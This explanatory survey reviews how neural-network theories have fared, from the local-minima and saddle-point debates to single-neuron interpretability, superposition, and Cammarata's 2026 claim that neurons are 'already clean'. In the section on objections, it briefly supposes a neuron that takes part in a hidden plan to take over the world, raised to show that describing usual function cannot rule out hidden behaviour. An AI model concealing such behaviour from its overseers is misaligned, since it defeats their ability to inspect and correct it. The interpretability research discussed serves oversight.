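# How well theories of neural networks have held up: the record of interpretability and training-dynamics explanations

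## What these theories claim and what counts as revising one

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Networks can now hold conversations, write software and prove theorems, but nobody wrote down the steps they follow. Researchers have to discover how a network works by studying it, and they have proposed many explanations since the 1980s. Some held up in later tests. Others were true only of small models, or described what happens correctly but gave the wrong reason for it, and a few were false.

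### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which takes in a list of numbers $x$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function $\phi$ to give the output $a = \phi(w \cdot x + b)$. A layer is a row of neurons that work side by side and feed the next row. "Activation" can mean one neuron's output or the whole list of outputs at a layer. A popular choice for $\phi$ is the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If $\phi$ returned its input unchanged, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. Engineers rarely use such "linear networks", but theorists like them because the mathematics is tractable.

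Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that every later layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, for example from a name to a pronoun that refers to it. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which are plain stacks of neurons, work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

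Training usually starts from random weights. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over $n$ training examples:

$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases together. Gradient descent works out which way the loss slopes and takes a small step downhill, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla F(\theta)$, again and again. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. Training error is the error on the examples used for fitting, and test error is the error on examples held back. A network with low test error generalizes.

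### Two families of theory, and five outcomes

Theories of the trained network concern what a finished model represents and computes, such as which property of the input a neuron's activation tracks or which heads and layers produce a given behaviour. Theories of training concern how gradient descent arrives at such a model and why that model works on new data. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) divides test error into three parts, which shows how much a theory of training has to cover. One part remains even with the best possible weights, another comes from failing to find those weights, and the third appears only on new data.

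In both families, it helps to separate an effect from the explanation given for it. For example, researchers can test whether large networks trained from different random starts end up about equally good. If they do, the proposed explanation, that their loss has no bad local minima, could still be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a similar distinction for trained models. Two programs can sort the same list correctly by different methods, and likewise an account that reproduces a model's outputs may not match the intermediate steps that produce them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an account as an explanation only if it matches those steps too.

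A claim that later researchers have tested falls under one of five headings:

- *Held*: later tests, including tests on new models, support the claim much as its authors first stated it.
- *Narrowed*: the claim is true, but of fewer models, tasks or conditions than its authors first said.
- *Mechanism replaced*: the effect is real, but the explanation first given for it was wrong or incomplete. Researchers need not have agreed on a successor.
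- *Overturned*: the central claim itself failed a later test.
- *Contested*: informed researchers still disagree, and no test has settled the matter.

A line of research can receive more than one of these verdicts because it usually contains several claims. The old worry about local minima is a good example.

### A worked case: bad local minima

The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each point is one setting of the weights. At a critical point, the ground is level in every direction. A critical point is a local minimum if no nearby point is lower, and a global minimum if no point anywhere is lower. It is a saddle point if the ground rises in some directions and falls in others. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the curvature. A positive eigenvalue means the loss curves upward along the corresponding direction, and a negative eigenvalue means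 it curves downward.

Two toy networks show the difference. The loss $(vw-1)^2$ has a critical point at $v=w=0$, where its value is 1. The Hessian there has eigenvalues $2$ and $-2$, so the point is a saddle, and a small step with $v=w$ lowers the loss toward zero. The loss $(1-\max(0,w))^2$ is 1 for every negative $w$, so gradient descent that starts there never moves, although the global minimum is at $w=1$.

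Researchers feared that real networks were full of traps like that flat stretch. In the expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert complained that enthusiasts spoke "as though becoming trapped on local maxima were rarely a serious problem". (They wrote of maxima because they pictured training as climbing rather than descending.) Experience seemed to support them. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014), Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues recall that the small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s converged unreliably, and that this reputation helped push the field toward methods with convex losses, which have no bad local minima. As late as 2006, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues reported in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* that gradient descent from random starting weights often seemed to get stuck in poor solutions, so they trained the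 layers one at a time first.

LeCun (2007) already disagreed in his talk *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?* He conceded that gradient descent is unreliable when a network is only just big enough for its task, but he advised making the network much larger than necessary. He argued that large networks gave very consistent results because many of their local minima are equivalent, so it does not matter which one training reaches.

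Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, gave a reason to doubt that local minima were the obstacle to training. Suppose that each of $N$ directions at a critical point were as likely to curve up as down, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them curve up would be $2^{-N}$, which for 100 weights is below one in $10^{30}$. This calculation only gives the intuition, and the paper relied on a result from physicists who studied random functions of many variables. In such functions, critical points with high loss almost always have many downward directions, and the local minima have losses close to that of the global minimum. If network losses behave the same way, training that stalls at a high loss would be near a saddle, on a plateau flat enough to look like a minimum.

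Dauphin and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave like random functions, using a small network on shrunken versions of two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes). They searched for critical points, where the slope is zero, using Newton's method, which relies on the Hessian. At these points, the share of downward directions rose with the loss, as the theory of random functions predicts.

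Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive the connection instead of only measuring it. They wrote the output of a ReLU network as a sum over all paths from input to output. Each path contributes an input multiplied by the weights along it, or nothing if a neuron on the path is off. They assumed that the inputs on different paths are independent, though in a real network one input feeds many paths. They also assumed that every path has the same chance of being on, whatever the input, and that the weights are heavily redundant and evenly spread. These assumptions give the loss the form of a spherical spin glass, a physicist's model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. Mathematicians had already proved that the local minima of large spin glasses concentrate in a band just above the global minimum, and that the number outside the band shrinks exponentially with size.

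Choromanska and colleagues also trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer of 25 to 500 neurons on reduced MNIST images. The final test losses varied less among larger networks. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 at 25 neurons to 0.41 at 500, so searching for the lowest training loss seemed less and less useful as networks grew. They called some of their assumptions "possibly unrealistic".

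For a few years the theory seemed to be moving toward the simpler claim that every local minimum is a global one. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved this for deep linear networks, settling a conjecture from 1989. His extension to nonlinear networks needed an independence assumption like Choromanska's. That same year, *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) presented concrete datasets for which the loss has a strongly suboptimal local minimum.

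*Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) ended the general hope by proving that bad local minima can exist at any width and any depth, for nearly every nonlinear $\phi$. It also gave a counterexample to an older theorem, which stated that a network with one hidden layer has no bad local minima once it has at least as many neurons as training examples. The older proof had shown that from any point, after an arbitrarily small push, a downhill path leads to the global minimum. But a point can satisfy that condition and still be a local minimum if the push goes slightly uphill. The most general version of Ding and colleagues' result uses specially chosen target outputs, and their proof does not show how often training reaches such minima.

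A weaker claim did hold up. Sun and colleagues describe a theorem that rules out bad basins, meaning enclosed hollows with no global minimum inside, when the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples. Counterexamples exist with one neuron fewer. Large models have far more training examples than neurons in any layer, so the theorem does not directly apply to them.

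Experiments then showed that bad minima exist but are easy to avoid. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 to a loss of 1.57. They then started a multilayer network from weights that computed roughly the same function, and its loss stayed at 1.57 after training. The same kind of network reached 0.006 from ordinary random weights. With starting biases scattered between −50 and 50, it ended at about 2.3, roughly the loss from guessing uniformly among ten classes. Goldblum and colleagues concluded that networks avoid bad minima because practitioners have spent years tuning starting weights and optimizers.

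The measurements behind the saddle-point picture held up less well. Newton's method is used to find critical points, where the slope is zero, but it can also stop where the slope is nonzero and does not change along its own direction. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, ran a related method 100 times on a small network. Only 14% of the runs ended at a likely critical point, while 28% ended at one of these false stopping points and the rest at neither. When they plotted the flattest point from each run, Dauphin's curve appeared again, although most of the points on it were not critical points. The curve therefore may not describe what Dauphin and colleagues thought it did. Frye and colleagues could not repeat the 2014 experiment exactly because the 2014 paper left out details of the procedure.

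The spin-glass derivation fell out of use more quietly. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) extended it beyond ReLU networks but described its assumptions as "very strong". By the time *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* appeared in 2023, researchers had given up deriving explicit links between neural networks and spin glasses, and used spin glasses as a convenient setting for studying gradient descent.

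The old belief about bad local minima is best classed as narrowed. They do trap small networks and badly started ones, but they are not usually what limits a large network with sensible starting weights. LeCun and Choromanska both reported that large networks are consistent, and that finding held. The spin-glass explanation for it belongs under mechanism replaced, in the sense that it was incomplete. The general claim that large networks have no bad local minima is overturned. Whether saddle points are the main difficulty is contested. Sun and colleagues still listed the question as open in 2020, and Frye's result weakened the best numerical evidence that they are.

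### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem is certain only for networks that meet its assumptions, and the spin-glass episode shows how much a conclusion can depend on them. Evidence about trained models has different gaps. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes these gaps by comparing interpretability with neuroscience. Observing a single neuron shows how it responds to the tested inputs, but may miss information spread over many neurons. This problem is worse if networks store more features than they have dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from the activations, shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. A second network can learn a dictionary of features from the activations, but more than one dictionary can fit the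 same model.

Interventions test causes more directly. Researchers can ablate a component (switch it off or replace its output), or patch in activations from another run, and see whether the behaviour changes. If it does, the component matters, but what it does may remain unclear. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region stopped the song at once, while birds with permanent damage to it recovered. Language models also partly compensate when an attention head is missing. Claims about circuits, small sets of parts said to carry out one behaviour, rest largely on such interventions. Researchers can also apply a method to a null model, such as an untrained network. If the method finds the same structure there, it has revealed little about training. Small networks allow the most complete check, since researchers can sometimes write out the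 whole algorithm and compare it with the weights, but large models may not work the same way.

In theories of training, a measured quantity may correlate with test error because a third factor affects both. Changing that quantity while holding the rest of training fixed is a stronger test than correlation. Regularities across many models can support good predictions without identifying a mechanism. A replication audit repeats published work, ideally with new models and independent code, to check whether the effect recurs. An effect can recur while its explanation remains in doubt, as Frye's curve illustrates.

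## Observing single neurons: from one concept per neuron to superposition and back

The most direct way to study a trained network is to pick one neuron, run many inputs through the network and see which ones activate that neuron most. If they all show dogs, the neuron may be a dog detector. A network made mostly of such neurons would be fairly easy to understand. Researchers were hopeful about this approach in the 2010s, but by 2023 most had given up on it for language models. In 2026 several groups returned to it.

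### Neurons that prefer one class

Some early results supported the idea that single neurons represent recognizable concepts. In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues at Google trained a large network on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos and found one neuron that responded strongly to human faces and another that responded to cats. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found a neuron in a language model whose activation followed the sentiment of product reviews. But Christian Szegedy and colleagues had already cast doubt on the idea in 2013, when they found that the images that most activated a random mixture of neurons in an image model looked about as coherent as those that most activated a single neuron.

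For image classifiers, the hope could be measured. A class-selective neuron responds much more to one class of image than to the others. Ari Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over all other classes. A neuron that treats all classes alike scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. If a network recognizes dogs by means of dog neurons, ablating the most selective neurons should do the most damage. Morcos and colleagues found that the score was a poor guide to the damage. Bolei Zhou and colleagues replied the same year that overall accuracy is too blunt a measure. In their experiments, removing one neuron barely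 changed overall accuracy but could badly hurt accuracy on a few particular classes.

Ablation has another weakness, because other neurons may carry the same information as the removed one. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Matthew Leavitt and Morcos (2020) avoided this problem by adding a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalized selectivity, so the network could adapt as it learned. On CIFAR-10, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of test accuracy, and nearly to zero with a drop of about two percentage points. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than two points. Raising selectivity above its natural level lowered accuracy in every case they tried. Class-selective neurons exist, and some matter for their own class, but the evidence overturns the claim that good classifiers depend on them.

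### The cat-and-car neuron

A neuron can represent an understandable feature that doesn't correspond to any one class. A neuron that detects curves scores low on class selectivity because curves occur in every class, yet a person can easily describe it. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. They proposed that its neurons mostly stand for understandable features, which the weights combine into circuits. For example, one neuron detected cars by combining a window detector for the upper part of its field of view with a wheel detector for the lower part.

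Some neurons did not fit the idea of one concept per neuron. Neuron 4e:55, for example, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things polysemantic. The car circuit seemed to show how they arise. In the layer after the car detector, the car feature appeared to spread into a group of neurons that mostly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues thought this let the network use fewer neurons. Because dogs and cars seldom occupy the same patch of an image, the same neurons could serve for both, and later layers could work out from the overall pattern which was present. They called this superposition.

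### Five features in two dimensions

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic gave the idea a mathematical form in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their toy network receives a list $x$ of $n$ features, squeezes it into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and tries to reproduce the original list:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b).$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. The entry of $W^T W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of the directions for features $i$ and $j$, which measures how much feature $j$ leaks into the output for feature $i$. If all the directions were perpendicular, there would be no leakage, but a space with $m$ dimensions can have at most $m$ perpendicular directions.

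Take five features and two dimensions. The best the network can do for all five is to spread their directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Each direction then has a dot product of $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ with its two neighbours and $\cos 144° \approx -0.81$ with the two directions further away. If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, then

$$W^T W x = (1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31).$$

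The ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, leaving a false signal of 0.31 for each neighbour, which the bias can remove. If $W$ makes every direction about 20% longer, the entries grow to 1.45 for the feature itself and 0.45 for its neighbours. A bias of −0.45 then brings them to exactly 1 and 0. So two numbers can store any one of five features without error, as long as the features take only the values 0 and 1.

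Errors occur when two features are present at once. If features 1 and 3 are both on, each pushes the other below zero, so neither appears in the output. Feature 2, which lies between them, appears with a value of 0.45 even though it is absent. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of this work, gives the example of a network that represents "dog" and "heart" at the same time and might treat the result as "apple".

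How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more then occur together in about one input in a thousand, and storing all five features in two dimensions gives an average squared error of about 0.0013. A network that gave two features a dimension each and filled in the other three with their average values would have an error of about 0.03, more than twenty times as large. If each feature is present half the time, storing all five is worse, with an error of about 1.5 compared with 0.75 for storing only two. Elhage and colleagues saw the same shift when they trained networks on features that could take any value between 0 and 1. When features were common, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When features were absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in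 a pentagon.

Superposition is more useful in larger spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The toy model therefore gave a good reason why networks might use superposition, but it did not show that superposition explains any particular polysemantic neuron. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes Neel Nanda's glossary on this point. Superposition among neurons implies that some are polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. For example, a small network can multiply $x$ and $y$ by computing $(x+y)^2/4 - (x-y)^2/4$. Some of its neurons respond when either number is large, so they look polysemantic, although the network has only two features to store and two dimensions available.

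### The low scores of 2023

Two measurements in 2023 convinced many researchers that the neurons of language models were mostly unreadable. In one, Steven Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tested all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. They had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron based on passages that activated it, then predict the neuron's activations on text from the explanation alone. The explanation captured more than half of the variation in activations for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

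In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The group also trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the neurons' activations into features. A human rater scored neurons and features from 0 to 14 for interpretability without knowing which were which. The rater saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

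Both tests were strict. The OpenAI test counted a neuron as unreadable if GPT-4 missed the pattern or described it badly. A neuron with a clear meaning at high activations could score poorly on Anthropic's scale if its weak activations looked like noise. Still, superposition predicted scores like these, and most of the field turned to sparse autoencoders.

### Small circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons it takes to control a behaviour, and set aside the question of what a neuron means. Their main test was on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. For example, after reading "The secretaries near the cars", the model must prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this choice using 300 pairs of sentences,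 then tested the result on 40 other pairs.

They kept the top-ranked neurons as they were and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. If the preference for the right verb stayed as strong as before, the chosen neurons were sufficient. They also replaced only the chosen neurons' activations with their averages, to see whether the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. The model has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or roughly 459,000 for every token.

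Earlier studies had found that neuron circuits were much larger than circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues traced the gap to two choices of method. Those studies took their "neurons" from the output of the MLP layer, after a matrix has mixed the activations. Using the activations from before that matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Estimating each neuron's effect more accurately closed the rest of the gap.

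A plausible explanation for the first result is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so training tends to align useful quantities with single neurons. Nothing favors this alignment after the mixing matrix, so part of the case against neurons came from measuring there instead of before the matrix. But a small circuit can still be hard to interpret, since each of the 200 neurons could do unrelated jobs in other sentences. Number agreement is also one of the simplest parts of grammar.

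### Cammarata rereads his own evidence

The strongest claim came from Cammarata, who had helped make the case for superposition. In October 2026, by then working at the interpretability company Goodfire, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the best-known examples.

He went back to the cat-and-car neuron and proposed that it detects a single thing, a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. This reading predicts how the neuron will respond to other images. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for fox faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that V-shaped flames also excite it and that round shapes lower its activation. Under superposition, unrelated things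 share a neuron because they rarely occur together, which gives no reason to expect this neuron to respond to foxes and flames as well.

Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision on 30 October corrected the new reading, clarifying that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share a V shape. That is a weaker claim than "it is a V detector". It explains why one neuron responds to both cats and cars, but someone could still reasonably say the neuron has two meanings.

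The car circuit fared worse. If the network had stored the car feature across dog neurons to save space, some later neuron would have to recover it from their combined pattern. Cammarata now says no later neuron does this. He also knows of no other published circuit with the same form. He helped discover the circuit, and it was the only one *Zoom In* offered as an example of superposition, so his account removes the original evidence for superposition from vision models. The hypothesis could still be true.

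Cammarata's other evidence from vision models comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. He trained new versions of the same size on the same data, with architectural improvements that engineers adopted after InceptionV1 to help deep layers learn, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then varied the size of the network over a 300-fold range. The small networks had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Superposition suggests that a network with too few neurons should instead start to pack unrelated features together.

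This is the best evidence in the essay because it tests a case in which the two explanations conflict, but it covers only one family of image classifiers. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports the opposite for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Mixtures of neurons found by principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand than those from single neurons. Old architectures may be messier, as Cammarata believes, but if so, his conclusion holds only for well-designed networks, not for neural networks in general.

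Cammarata and his colleagues did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Neurons in such models can take positive or negative values, and the audit judged each sign, or "pole", separately. Cammarata estimates in his essay that about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, though many of these also have minor, related uses. About 7% combine two related jobs, and the team could not yet explain the other 2–4%.

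Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". *I Can See Everything*, a long commentary on the essay, quotes another of his examples, a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too.

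### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

*I Can See Everything* warns against reading the fifty-fold difference between the 2023 and 2026 figures as a fifty-fold improvement in understanding. The figures are hard to compare because the models differ in size and are years apart. The unit also changed from a whole neuron in 2023 to one pole of a neuron in 2026, so a neuron with one meaning for positive values and another for negative values can count as two successes.

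Above all, the criterion changed from whether a short explanation predicted a neuron's activations well enough, in 2023, to whether those activations seemed to have one main function, in 2026. A neuron can easily meet the 2026 standard and fail the 2023 one. Cammarata mentions a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. An auditor can count the weaker responses as related to the main one, but GPT-4 would have had trouble predicting them from the explanation "the Titanic".

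Cammarata writes that the percentage depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what one counts as a single thing, and he opposes using the same threshold for all neurons. About 97% of neurons in the sets he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations, but those samples were small. He included a figure mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

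For a closer comparison, the Hindustan Times article reports that Cammarata also used modern AI tools to examine 500 randomly chosen neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 study. He judged that about 70% have one main meaning. A random sample of that size is accurate to within about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap between this figure and the 2023 study's 1.7%. His better tools and more lenient criterion both raise the number, but leniency is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The old conclusion that almost no neurons in GPT-2 XL are readable was probably due more to the method than to the model.

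### Objections, and a companion paper

Reactions varied widely. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. *The Beauty of Something Grown* was also hopeful, but acknowledged that Cammarata "may well not be right". Nanda found the work interesting, but IBTimes UK quotes him as calling it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

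He also worries about completeness. Understanding some of a neuron's functions does not guarantee that it has no others. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron that recognizes pointed objects might also play a part in a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The problem is serious for anyone who wants to rule out hidden behaviour, because a description of a neuron's usual function does not cover its rare ones.

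The looseness objection is a strong one, because a patient reader can think of some link between almost any two things. A description is more convincing if it predicts activations that its author has not yet seen. The companion paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested this. Published on 10 November, it reports results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called "experts".

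AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Using only the description, a second model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This was a fairly easy test, because random text usually has nothing to do with a neuron's subject. Simulating a neuron was harder. The researchers removed the neuron and substituted activations predicted token by token from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage from the removal that any replacement could have repaired. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

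Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Weak activations therefore contribute little on average, which partly justifies focusing on strong ones. Nanda's worry about completeness remains, because an average over ordinary text reveals little about rare behaviour, and the part that a plan depends on could be in the remaining few percent.

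Tigges and colleagues concede in the companion paper that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They group a neuron's strong activations by which earlier components cause them and which later components use them, rather than asking whether the neuron stands for one concept. Most neurons have one such group, or one that matters far more than the others. This claim is more careful and better supported than the one in the essay's title.

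An outside group, inneratom-ai (2026), soon tested how far the sparsity result extends. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measures how many neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the larger models have many more neurons.

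They also found that the Goodfire figure depends on which experts are counted. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched the one expert in the Qwen model that processes every token. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert, so the neurons there receive a narrow range of inputs. inneratom-ai had not yet run that check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on which token is being processed.

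These results are compatible with the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plan to test separately. But they limit how useful the claim would be in practice, because a researcher with a good description of every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model would still have hundreds of thousands of active neurons to consider for each word. The 200 neurons that Arora's group found are consistent with this, since they determine only one choice between two verb forms while everything else stays at its average, whereas a low loss on ordinary text requires the model to do everything at once.

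### What a neuron contributes, and how models recall facts

The studies of readability so far looked mainly at what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron does once active. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by an activation whose size and sign can change from one token to the next. Shone and Dunlap translated these vectors into words with the Jacobian lens, a tool from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026).

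One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows why this helps. It fires for a question about a password-cracking program and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model's output toward "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Someone who saw only the two inputs would call the neuron polysemantic, and an automated description of when it fires does not mention John.

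In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure is a share of occasions and concerns neurons' outputs, whereas the 2–4% in Cammarata's audit is a share of neurons and concerns their inputs. A neuron that fires in a dozen unrelated situations doesn't count toward the 1% as long as what it adds each time makes sense as one concept. The result is therefore compatible with the old observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, but it weakens the inference that those neurons must be doing unrelated things.

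Shone and Dunlap then studied how models store facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, which rules out the simplest picture, in which one neuron holds one fact. Researchers had long suspected that a model spreads each fact over many neurons, and many took this as another sign that single neurons are the wrong thing to study. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still follow how the model arrives at it.

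Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their meaning and used them, with no further training, to detect harmful text and to steer a model's behaviour. For detection, the neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples but better than keyword search. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods, which would be surprising if researchers had only imagined the neurons' meanings. But the weaker detection results suggest that a few well-chosen neurons do not capture everything a model represents about harmful text.

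The 2026 work narrows the claim that language-model neurons are polysemantic. Some neurons are, and many more count as polysemantic if one includes weak activations or looks only at inputs. Researchers disagree about whether superposition explains the smaller group.

### Why superposition could still be right

Superposition could be widespread in the residual stream even if every MLP neuron had one clear meaning. In fact, such neurons would make it likely. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and each adds its own vector to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions, which is 112 neurons per dimension. Many neurons may share a meaning, but if together they represent more than 4,096 different things, their directions cannot all be perpendicular, and some must overlap as in the pentagon.

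The toy model itself also fits the residual stream better than it fits neurons. In the formula $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$, the squeezed list $Wx$ passes through no nonlinear function of its own. If $R$ is any rotation, replacing $W$ with $RW$ gives

$$(RW)^T(RW) = W^T R^T R\, W = W^T W,$$

so the output stays the same. The pentagon can point in any direction, and no single coordinate of the squeezed list has a special meaning. The same holds, at least roughly, for the coordinates of the residual stream, which is why researchers do not usually expect to read them one at a time. Elhage and colleagues did build a second version with a ReLU on the squeezed list, and some of its neurons became polysemantic. Only that version says anything direct about MLP neurons, and it is the one that Cammarata's evidence calls into question.

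Cammarata's broader thesis, that networks learn nearly everywhere by the single principle of grouping similar things together, goes further than his data on neurons. Extending it to the residual stream would require showing how later layers avoid confusing thousands of overlapping directions, or that far fewer of them are in use at once than the count of neurons suggests. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of Cammarata's company, Goodfire, describes MLP layers as already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expects researchers to need different tools for the residual stream and for attention.

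## Learned dictionaries tested against simpler methods

If the coordinates of the residual stream have no meaning of their own, researchers need a way to find directions that do. From 2023 their main tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), the second network that Bricken's group trained alongside its test of neurons. An SAE learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and a rule for rewriting any activation as a sum of a few of them. Many researchers hoped the dictionary would list everything a model represents. In 2025 several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the SAEs usually did worse.

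### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the pentagon example, a network stored five features in two numbers. An SAE is meant to recover the five features from those two numbers. It receives only activations, with no information about what the features are.

The first half of the SAE, the encoder, takes an activation $h$ and computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

The list $z$ has one number for each dictionary entry, and there are many more entries than numbers in $h$. Public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, turn 3,584 numbers into between 16,000 and a million. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the entries' directions $d_i$:

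$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i.$$

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the entries used:

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

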